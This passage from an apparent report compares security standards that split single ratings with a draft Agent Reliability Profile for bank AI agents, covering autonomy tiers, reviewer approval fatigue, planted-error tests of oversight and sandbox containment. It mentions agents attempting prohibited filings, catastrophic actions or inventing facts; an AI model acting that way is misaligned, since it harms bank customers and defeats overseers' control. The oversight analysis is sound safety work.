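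But the same post describes evidence that simple weighted scores can predict better than the intuition of experienced clinicians, even when people choose the weights by intuition. People are often good at identifying which factors matter but worse at judging their combined effect. These scores are credible because researchers compared the predictions with what happened to patients. A bank could do the same for its agents by recording incidents and near misses and checking whether agents in Tier 1 cause more harm than those in Tier 3. It would also have to record impact, review and tools separately to work out which part of the score to correct.

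## Security standards that split a single level

Two public security standards, the US government's guidance on online identity and the criteria that governments use to rate the security of computer products, each began with a single scale and later split it into several. A bank that recorded impact, review and tools separately would be making the same change.

### Four levels of assurance

The identity guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies covers two checks. Identity proofing establishes who a person is, for example by inspecting a passport when they open an account. When someone later logs in, authentication establishes that they control the account, for example by asking for a password and a code from a separate device.

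Until 2017, one number covered both. Burr, Dodson and colleagues (2013), in *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, set technical requirements for four levels of assurance.

| Level | Identity proofing | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Any method, including a simple password |
| 2 | The applicant presents identifying documents or information | One factor, such as a password |
| 3 | Someone verifies the documents or information | Two factors |
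| 4 | The applicant appears in person | Two factors, including a hardware device |

Agencies chose a level according to how serious the consequences of an error would be. A system's level was that of its weakest part, a rule known as the "low watermark". A system with Level 3 identity proofing and a Level 2 password was therefore at Level 2 overall. Burr and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would target the weakest part.

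It is often fair to assume that a system is about as weak as its weakest part. Suppose, with invented figures, that impostors open 0.1% of the accounts on a benefits website and thieves break into 2% through weak logins. If each case costs $1,000, the expected loss per account is $1 from impostors and $20 from thieves. Perfect identity checks would save only the $1, so the site is about as weak as its login.

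The assumption fails when a service needs one check much more than the other. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017) gives the example of a government "health tracker" where users enter their own health information. The agency may not need to know who they are, so identity proofing would prevent little or no harm. But a stolen login would expose someone's health information, so the account still needs strong authentication.

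None of the four levels fit this service well. Level 1 allowed any login method, so the agency could have used two-factor login, but the overall level would still have been 1. For the level itself to guarantee two-factor login, officials had to require Level 3, which also meant verifying every user's identity.

### Three separate scales

The 2017 revision, SP 800-63-3, replaced the four levels with separate scales for identity proofing (IAL), authentication (AAL) and federation (FAL). In federation, a service accepts a login that another organisation has checked, and FAL covers how well the message between them is protected.

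| Level | Proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) | Federation (FAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users describe themselves, and nobody checks | One factor is enough | The message carries a digital signature |
| 2 | Someone checks evidence of identity, remotely or in person | Two factors | Only the receiving service can decrypt the message |
| 3 | A trained representative checks it in person | Two factors, with hardware and protection against fake login sites | The user also proves possession of a cryptographic key |

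The health tracker can now use IAL1 with AAL2 or AAL3. A government site that accepts résumés can also use IAL1, because anyone may upload a résumé, but it needs at least AAL2 to protect the personal details inside. The employer will need to confirm the applicant's identity before hiring, but the website doesn't have to.

Grassi and colleagues explain that bundling the requirements "sometimes has unintended consequences" and can burden agencies unnecessarily. They also treat excessive proofing as a failure, because an agency that collects identity documents it doesn't need then has to store and protect them. NIST's *Change Log* gives "strong pseudonymous authentication" as an example of why proofing and authentication needed independent treatment. NIST (2022) adds, in answers to common questions, that separate levels better match how the market supplies identity services.

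The separate scales do not allow every combination. A US executive order requires multiple authentication factors when an agency makes personal data accessible online, which rules out AAL1 in most cases.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1, no personal data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| IAL1, personal data | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| IAL2 | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
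| IAL3 | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

This design is fully factored and does not rank the combinations. Grassi and colleagues warn against assuming that a system with IAL1 and AAL2 is less secure than one with IAL2 and AAL2, since the extra identity proofing may protect nothing.

Separating the factors also exposed a problem with the old Level 2. NIST's staff found that it combined a checked identity with an account protected only by a password. The executive order forbade this for accounts that gave access to personal information, and many federal systems were at Level 2 at the time. Level 2 had looked like a moderate choice because a single number covered both a fairly strong identity check and a weak login check.

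### What the 2025 revision changed

According to NIST, an early draft of the 2017 guidelines treated identity and authentication as separate metrics but mapped them to an overall level, so they could still be converted to the old system. The final version dropped the overall level.

The next revision, SP 800-63-4, came out in July 2025. It keeps separate levels for proofing, authentication and federation, according to NIST's project page. The larger changes are in how agencies choose those levels. Under the 2017 version, agencies followed flowcharts and could not change an assessed level to fit what they were able to implement, though they could substitute comparable controls. According to NIST's slides, the revision removes the flowcharts, introduces "tailoring" of levels after the initial assessment, and encourages teams from different parts of an agency to assess risk together. It also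 adds measures for checking how well an identity system performs once it is running.

Some level definitions changed too. ATARC's (2026) guide to selecting levels under the new revision has separate sections on changes to the identity and authentication definitions. An agency that records a level such as "IAL1" therefore also needs to record which revision it used.

### The Orange Book

Computer security evaluation went through a similar change earlier. In 1983, the US defence department published criteria, commonly called the Orange Book, to encourage manufacturers to build computers that could safely hold classified information. The later edition (Department of Defense, 1985) distinguishes two types of requirement. Feature requirements cover what a system does, such as controlling who can open a file. Assurance requirements cover the evidence that those features work, such as testing and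 design analysis.

The Orange Book rated security features and assurance on a single scale. Its classes ran from D, for products with minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users decided who could see their files. From B1 upward, the system also had to enforce labels such as Secret and Top Secret, so that even a file's owner could not share it with someone who lacked clearance. Assurance also rose along the scale, and the last step, from B3 to A1, added only assurance.

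The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) calls features and assurance "potentially independent". It illustrates this with two painted picnic tables that look identical, although only one is made of treated wood and will last. Similarly, when two products have the same features, a buyer can't tell from those features how well each product was built.

No Orange Book class described a product that combined ordinary file-sharing controls, as in C2, with the rigorous analysis that B3 required. To get a rating above C2, the manufacturer had to add mandatory labels, even if the customer had no classified information and would never use them.

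The ladder also left out some features entirely. It focused on secrecy, while many businesses cared at least as much about integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised changes. The National Research Council points out that a system designed around a well-known model of commercial integrity might not qualify for an Orange Book rating, and that if it did, it would get no extra credit for its integrity features.

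The government's evaluators replied that it was too early to rate integrity because nobody had a formal mathematical model of it. The committee was unconvinced, because the Orange Book required systems to match a formal model only at level B2 and above, and most rated systems in commercial use were below that.

A class could also hide which requirements a product had missed, and how many. An early draft of the Orange Book gave IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a likely C2 product, but evaluators rated it C1 in 1984. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that discussion at the time centred on one missing control, a guarantee that new files would not contain data left over from deleted ones.

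### ITSEC and the Common Criteria

*Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC), the joint criteria of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, covers features and assurance in separate chapters, with assurance levels from E1 to E6 (Department of Trade and Industry, 1991). The National Research Council compared a 1990 draft, which numbered its feature classes from F1 to F10, with the Orange Book.

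| Orange Book class | Approximate ITSEC features | Approximate ITSEC assurance |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | F2 | E2 |
| B1 | F3 | E3 |
| B2 | F4 | E4 |
| B3 | F5 | E5 |
| A1 | F5 | E6 |

The company that wanted ordinary sharing controls and rigorous analysis could now ask for feature class F2 with assurance level E5. The first five feature classes and the six assurance levels make 30 combinations, and the Orange Book's six classes above D cover only six of them. Any Orange Book rating has an ITSEC equivalent, but converting an ITSEC rating to an Orange Book one loses information. The committee warned that this could leave some products "underrated", and a product rated F2 and E5 would presumably become a C2.

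The Common Criteria, an international scheme signed in 1999, replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. Like ITSEC, it separates feature requirements from assurance requirements. It also lets a manufacturer have a product evaluated once for many countries, whereas American companies had previously needed separate US and European evaluations. That benefit comes from countries agreeing on one scheme, and they could have achieved it with a scheme that rated features and assurance together on a single scale.

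### The costs of more combinations

The draft ITSEC allowed, in principle, 960 combinations of ratings, compared with six classes on the Orange Book's scale. It had five base classes, six assurance levels and five other feature classes, F6 to F10, which covered matters such as integrity and availability. A product could add any of those five to its base class, which gave 32 possible selections of extras and 960 combinations overall (5 × 6 × 32).

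Buyers would also find some products hard to compare. Even without the extras, the 30 combinations form 435 pairs, and in 150 of these, one product has stronger features while the other has higher assurance.

The National Research Council describes other advantages of a bundled ladder. Evaluators get faster at assessing products when many aim for the same rating. Manufacturers can spread development costs over more customers if everyone asks for one of a few ratings. The ladder's designers can also exclude bad combinations, such as elaborate access controls with no record of who used them. The committee also worried that manufacturers free to choose their own level of assurance might skimp on it for commercial reasons.

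It still recommended "somewhat unbundled" criteria. It argued that a simple ladder can mislead inexperienced buyers into thinking that a product's rating solves their security problem. It proposed optional guidelines to steer these buyers away from incompatible choices without forcing experienced buyers to accept the same packages.

Separate scales take more work to apply. Under the 2017 identity rules, an agency considers six kinds of harm, from embarrassment to physical injury, for each scale. A service that uses federation therefore needs up to 18 judgments, compared with six for a single level. In the 2025 announcement, NIST said it was preparing more implementation resources and exploring a digital tool to help with risk management.

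But a single ladder also needs guidance, though less than a split one. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains the reasoning behind a "risk index" for determining the lowest Orange Book class that defence agencies could use. The old identity levels also came with a five-step process for choosing one.

Standards soon offered ready-made packages again. ITSEC's annex gave ten example feature classes, and five of them, F-C1 to F-B3, took their names from the Orange Book. In 1992, NIST and NSA proposed "protection profiles", standard sets of requirements for a type of product, in the *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security*, a draft replacement for the Orange Book. The Common Criteria adopted such profiles and also grouped its assurance requirements into seven packages, EAL1 to EAL7.

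These packages keep much of the convenience of a single scale of levels. A buyer can ask for a known profile without studying every requirement, and anyone writing a new profile can combine the requirements differently without redefining other profiles. However, someone has to write and maintain the profiles, and buyers who need an unusual combination may still find few products that offer it.

### Whether the splits improved security

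There is little evidence that either split improved outcomes. NIST says that separate identity levels offer more flexibility, better privacy and less risk, but its explanations give no figures for fraud, stolen accounts or unnecessary identity checks before and after 2017. No study appears to have made that comparison, and one would be hard to do because the 2017 revision also changed the rules for passwords, remote proofing and account recovery. The performance measures in the 2025 revision may eventually produce useful data, but not a baseline from the old system.

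NIST kept the separate scales after eight years and thousands of comments. This suggests that agencies could work with them, but an organisation may also keep a scheme because changing it again would be expensive.

The history of computer evaluations is more discouraging. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its release while working for a manufacturer, lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998.

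| Class | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Some products appear more than once because evaluators assessed several versions. The Orange Book's designers had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up, and they nicknamed B1 "training wheels" for the higher classes. Few manufacturers got past B1, which Lipner attributes mainly to weak demand. Lipner reports that commercial customers neither needed nor used the mandatory labels.

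Customers who wanted more assurance also had to pay for labels they didn't want, but high assurance was expensive by itself, and they might have declined it even without the labels. Later experience under the Common Criteria suggests this. In its first years, evaluators still demanded extensive design documents, as they had under the Orange Book. Members of the scheme eventually concluded that these detailed examinations brought no benefit and switched to narrowly specified features with tests for each. In 2014, the US branch stated that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

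Lipner also writes that when independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". This criticism applies to the evaluations generally and doesn't compare bundled ratings with separate ones, so it can't show that the split failed. It does show that a more expressive rating need not make a product safer, especially if evaluators spend their time on documents that reveal little about how the product will withstand an attack.

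### Applying the comparison to agents

The two standards separated different things, and neither split exactly matches oversight and blast radius. ITSEC's distinction between features and assurance is closer to the difference between having a reviewer and knowing the reviewer's catch rate. It also applies to containment, since a sandbox can be on and still have a bug that lets commands out.

The identity scales are closer to separate settings for review and reach, but the risks combine differently. Weak proofing and weak login give an attacker two ways in, so the losses from each add up, and strengthening one does little to fix the other. Review and containment act on the same harmful action, so their effects multiply, as in the expected-harm formula. A low-watermark rule would give the well-contained server monitor from the first section the lowest rating because nobody reviews its actions.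 The case for letting one control make up for another is therefore stronger for agents than for identity systems, provided that the two controls don't fail together.

Public ratings also have to make sense to outsiders comparing products from different suppliers. The confusion that worried ITSEC's critics is therefore a bigger problem for a company that keeps an inventory of all its agents than for a developer choosing settings for one coding session.

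The practical reason for splitting a single scale does carry over to AI agents: the scale describes particular systems badly. NIST's old levels had no suitable place for a pseudonymous account with a strong login, and the Orange Book had no class for a system with ordinary features and high assurance. Codex's original single setting had a similar gap, since it offered no read-only mode without prompts until OpenAI divided it in two.

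Before changing anything, an organisation can check its own agents for such gaps. Without looking at the existing tiers, it could list what each agent needs to reach and which of its actions someone must review, then check whether any tier provides that combination. If none does, the agent ends up with either unnecessary prompts or unnecessary access, and unnecessary access is usually the more urgent problem. If only one agent in twenty has either problem, a documented exception will probably take less work than a new set of scales.

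## The Agent Reliability Profile for financial firms

The identity and computer-security standards split their single levels only after years of use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, proposes separate factors from the start for agents in banks. It sets out a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, that describes one deployed agent on four axes. Three of the six authors are at MLCommons, a non-profit consortium known for its benchmarks of AI hardware. One author, Michael Hsu, is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks.

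Banks, suppliers and regulators each describe agents in their own terms, which makes agents hard to compare. In April 2026, US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk, so banks have no official format for describing agents.

### A claim that can fail

A Profile claims that an agent works reliably within a stated scope, which Hsu and colleagues write as:

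S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, and O is the operating domain, meaning the task, data, customers and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the bank permits and prohibits. C is the control envelope, which covers technical limits as well as review steps and logs. The Profile also records the evidence, the minimum results the agent must achieve, and the changes that would void the claim.

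Hsu and colleagues prefer this to a single score because a tester can try to disprove each entry. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow an action outside the permitted set. The claim about controls fails if a control exists in the bank's documents but not in the running system. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) made a similar argument to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The July letter argued against a single, unlimited claim that a system is "safe".

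MLCommons (2025) had already published the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, on which a product moves up by meeting successive reliability thresholds for a particular task. Hsu and colleagues would accept a product's position on the ladder as supporting evidence but not as a substitute for a Profile, because the risk also depends on the access a bank gives the product.

Some minimum results, called floors, are pass-or-fail. If an agent fails a safety floor, the bank cannot issue the Profile, however well the agent performs on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, whose metrics the draft adopts, show why an average would be a poor guide. They calculate an agent's safety score like this:

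safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

The most severe violations count as 1, so an agent that does grave harm in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99 on safety. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions (consistency, robustness and predictability), including safety would raise its average to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of the average and treat it as a separate constraint.

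A floor's value depends on how thoroughly the agent is tested. An agent that attempts a catastrophic action in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 test runs without attempting one, and a 5% chance of completing 300. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many runs to require.

### An alert-triage agent on the four axes

The first axis has five tiers, which differ in what the agent does and in who takes over when it cannot continue.

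| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests; a person does the task | Not needed |
| T1 | Takes single actions, each on a person's command | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps; a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task; asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handoff |
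| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

An agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The bank then has to fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

One of the draft's two worked examples is an agent that investigates a bank's alerts about possible money laundering. It reads the case, writes up its findings and recommends an outcome.

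| Axis | Entry for the alert-triage agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2: the agent works each alert from start to finish, and an analyst approves before anything happens to the case |
| Operating domain | Retail customers' alerts for two patterns: splitting up transactions to avoid reporting rules, and moving money rapidly |
| Permitted actions | Read, analyse, draft, recommend |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, file a report with a regulator, freeze an account, contact a customer or third party, share customer data outside the case |
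| Control envelope | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |

The four permitted actions are the first four of twelve classes, A1 to A12, which run roughly from easy to hard to undo. Writing an internal case note is A5, moving funds is A9, and creating other agents or giving them credentials is A12.

The agent fails a minimum requirement if it attempts a prohibited filing or invents a fact in a draft. It must also recognise when an alert falls outside its domain, such as one about sanctions evasion. The Profile is valid for at most one month, or until the bank materially changes the model, tools, alert types or controls, if that happens sooner.

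The list of prohibited actions makes the claim much more specific than "T2" alone. If the bank later let the agent close low-risk cases after an analyst's approval, the tier could stay the same, but the new kind of action would void the Profile.

### Approval logs and planted errors

An agent counts as T2 only if its settings require approval and its logs show that people take time over their approvals and sometimes edit or reject what it proposes. If the logs consistently show reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. The tier therefore depends partly on how well review works, which most permission tiers don't take into account.

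The draft's suggested indicators are how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the request names the record or account that the action will affect. None is reliable by itself. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. But the median time between an agent's submission and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

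Yu and colleagues think the submissions probably waited longer in a queue while people spent less time inspecting them. A bank that treated slow approval as a sign of care would have concluded that these reviewers were becoming more careful. It could separate waiting time from inspection time by logging when a reviewer opens a request as well as when it arrives. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the agents' work had improved and deserved more approvals.

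The second problem also affects edits and rejections. If a supplier improves its agent, careful reviewers will find less to correct, so the agent could move to T3 because it makes few mistakes.

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring the catch rate directly by occasionally planting errors, much as Anthropic did when it tested human approval in Claude Code. For the alert-triage agent, a planted error could be a recommendation that cites another customer's transactions. If the reviewer approved the recommendation, software would stop it from taking effect.

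The estimate can still be rough. A reviewer who rejects 18 of 20 planted errors has an observed catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Twenty planted errors a month may also be a lot for someone who reviews only a few hundred proposals.

Airports have long used this kind of test. Their X-ray systems insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage, notify the screener immediately when a detected threat was a test, and flag people who need more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether planted targets also help people find rare real ones. If they do, the test would improve review as well as measure it. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some of the inserted images look unrealistic. An analyst who learns to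 recognise the bank's planted errors would score well without being any better at catching real ones.

Requiring more approvals after a poor result could worsen approval fatigue at the bank. In the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), safety peaks when the agent sends some, but not all, of its actions to a person. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage at specific hazards, which would add less work than another approval on every case.

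Moving a failed T2 agent to T3 is also a problem. A T3 agent is supposed to handle routine work alone and call a person when it is unsure or meets a hazard. An agent that requests approval for everything may have no such triggers, so it doesn't flag which requests matter. If people approve them all by reflex, the agent has neither T2's review nor T3's handoff. Under the draft's definitions, U might be more accurate until the bank adds and tests the triggers.

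Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which log patterns should change a tier. They also want protections for employees, since a bank could use the same logs to punish reviewers.

### When T4 may be safer than T3

The tiers rank agents by autonomy rather than by danger. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. They cite automation research which found that people supervising a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene.

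The two tiers therefore need different tests. For T3, the bank measures whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and gain proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime. For T4, the bank tests whether the system can stop a dangerous action, limit the damage, preserve important data and recover.

The expected-harm formula shows when the argument holds. In this invented example, each agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and an uncontained action costs $50,000. The unreliable T3 agent asks for help with 60% of its harmful actions, and the person stops half of those, so 30% are stopped. The T4 agent's safe state limits the loss to $5,000 in 95% of cases and fails in the other 5%, so the average loss is $7,250 per harmful action.

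| Agent | Harmful actions a person stops | Average loss from the others | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3, unreliable fallback | 30% | $50,000 | $350.00 |
| T3, reliable fallback | 90% | $50,000 | $50.00 |
| T4, tested safe state | 0% | $7,250 | $72.50 |
| T3, unreliable fallback and the same safe state | 30% | $7,250 | $50.75 |

The T4 agent is much safer than the first T3 agent but slightly less safe than the second. The last row shows that the T4 agent's advantage over the first T3 agent comes from the safe state, not from the absence of a person. If a bank can give a T3 agent the same safe state, even an unreliable person reduces expected harm further, provided the handoff itself does no damage.

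That condition will not always hold. The draft's example of T4 is a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under preset rules. Waiting for a person would delay customers at the till. A handoff can also leave a task half finished, with money taken from one account but not yet added to another.

Hsu and colleagues offer no incident data or measurements to support the comparison, and say only that the T4 agent "may" be safer. The comparison is still a useful warning to any bank that limits its agents to T3 because T4 sounds more dangerous.

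### Where the axes overlap

The four axes do not separate everything cleanly. Several features appear in more than one place.

| Feature | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Human approval | The definition of T2; approval gates in the control envelope |
| Limits enforced by software | The definition of T4; the control envelope |
| Sensitivity of data | A modifier attached to the tier; the operating domain; limits on data access in the control envelope |
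| Ease of undoing an action | A modifier attached to the tier; the order of the action classes; rollback in the control envelope |

Covering human approval in both the control envelope and the tier can be useful. The control envelope can record that an approval gate exists, while the tier depends on whether the people at that gate review anything. A regulator who saw an approval gate and a T3 tier in the same Profile would know that the gate existed but was not working. The Profile would distinguish the presence of oversight from its catch rate more clearly if it gave the measured catch rate its own field.

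The Profile also has no total score, so the repetition can't distort one as it did in the score for banks' agents. But Hsu and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use the four axes to sort agents by risk. A supervisor who did this by giving each axis points and adding them up would credit the same approval step twice.

The tier definitions cause more trouble. T0 is defined by what an agent can do, T2 by when a person approves, and T4 by both the lack of approval and the presence of limits. The alert-triage agent only reads, analyses, drafts and recommends, and an analyst decides every case, so it seems to fit both T0 and T2. The draft's example of T0 is a research tool that writes a summary for an analyst to publish. Two banks could put the same agent in different tiers even if they agreed about every action it could take.

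At the other end of the scale, an agent with neither approval nor enforced limits cannot be T4, so it is rated U. Refusing to certify such an agent is sensible. But if a T4 agent's sandbox stops working, its tier changes even though human involvement has not, so the autonomy axis partly measures containment.

Six modifiers accompany the tier: data sensitivity, reversibility, impact on customers and markets, how many people the agent affects, who is accountable for it, and whether its tools are fixed or change as it runs. Most of these describe what the agent could damage rather than how independently it acts. Because they are attached to the tier, someone who sorts agents by action class can easily miss them. For example, an agent that reads every customer's bank statements and one that reads public share prices are both A1, the lowest class. According to a footnote in the draft, the scale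 does not cover leaks and theft through security flaws.

This is a milder form of mixing than on ExxonMobil's ladder, where one rung combines several features without showing them separately. The bank can change the entry for data sensitivity without changing the tier, and readers can see both. Hsu and colleagues want the axes to work together as one test plan and do not claim that they are independent. They describe the control envelope as what makes a tier acceptable in a given domain. The separation mostly fails when people shorten the Profile to "a T2 agent", which they probably will in meetings. Moving the modifiers to the operating domain or the action classes would make that shorthand less misleading.

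### The cost of a full description

The draft lists twelve action classes, fifty-five controls in six layers, and fifty-two possible uses in finance. Each Profile describes one agent, so a bank does not have to consider every combination. Sixteen of the controls apply only to groups of agents or to agents built on a shared platform. The Profile for an ordinary agent still needs at least 59 entries: a tier, six modifiers, a domain, twelve action classes and 39 controls. For each control in use, the bank also records how it is configured, where the information came from and how anyone checked it.

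Renewal adds to the work. The Profiles in both worked examples expire after a month, so a bank with 100 similar agents would issue 1,200 Profiles a year. If someone spent an hour checking each one, that would take 1,200 hours, not counting any testing.

Hsu and colleagues try to keep this manageable with three levels of assurance.

| Level | Who tests the agent | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
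| 1, Asserted | Nobody; software compiles the Profile from documents and settings, and a named owner signs it | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2, Validated | The bank, in its own environment | No critical control failed in our tests |
| 3, Verified | A qualified outside assessor, using the same kind of tests | Someone else tested it and found the same |

A bank could cover all its agents cheaply at Level 1 and pay for Level 3 only where a failure would be serious. The four axes can have different levels. The Profile shows all four and uses the lowest as the headline level, like the "low watermark" in NIST's old identity rules. Comparing banks requires a separate benchmark in a shared test environment, which would be the most expensive part of the scheme.

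The levels reduce the cost of evidence, but the form is the same length at every level. Only the software that fills in the form can reduce the work of completing it. That software could be useful even without tests. For example, if a policy specifies read-only access but the agent's credentials allow writing, the Level 1 Profile records the conflict.

Level 1 is least informative about human review, the one thing settings cannot establish. It does not require the bank to plant errors or observe its reviewers, yet Hsu and colleagues say a setting alone does not make an agent T2. A Level 1 inventory of T2 agents could therefore list only agents that someone has configured to ask for approval. Requiring a sample of the approval logs for every T2 claim would take more work but would give the tier the meaning intended in the draft.

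Building agents on a shared platform saves more work. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, and anyone is unlikely to describe each one by hand. Under the draft, the platform gets its own Profile, which limits what any agent built there can do, and the agents inherit the platform's controls. An outside assessor can then verify the platform once. But one flaw in the platform would void every Profile that relies on it.

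TrustX for Finance, another scheme for banks, ends in a single risk tier, so a risk committee can sort its agents quickly. The Profile leaves the sorting to the bank, which still has to decide which agents need Level 3. Hsu and colleagues list the link between risk and assurance level as an open research question, and establishing that link will probably bring back some form of ranking.

### Trials and responses

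No bank seems to have published a Profile since the draft came out in September 2026, and no trial results or detailed responses have appeared, which is not surprising after three months. MLCommons says several banks belong to the working group behind the proposal, but that does not mean they will use it.

The draft presents MLCommons' non-profit status as a protection against commercial conflicts of interest. But the conference OSFF London lists the draft's lead author, Hsu, as a policy adviser to Stripe and Anthropic. Both companies have a stake in the subject, and the draft uses Stripe's agent platform as an example. These ties are a reason to want trials by people outside the group, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

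Hsu and colleagues plan to test first whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. The overlap between T0 and T2 would be a good test case. Banks would then produce Level 1 Profiles for real agents and measure how much effort this takes. The group may stop there if the Profiles take too much effort or do not help anyone make a decision.
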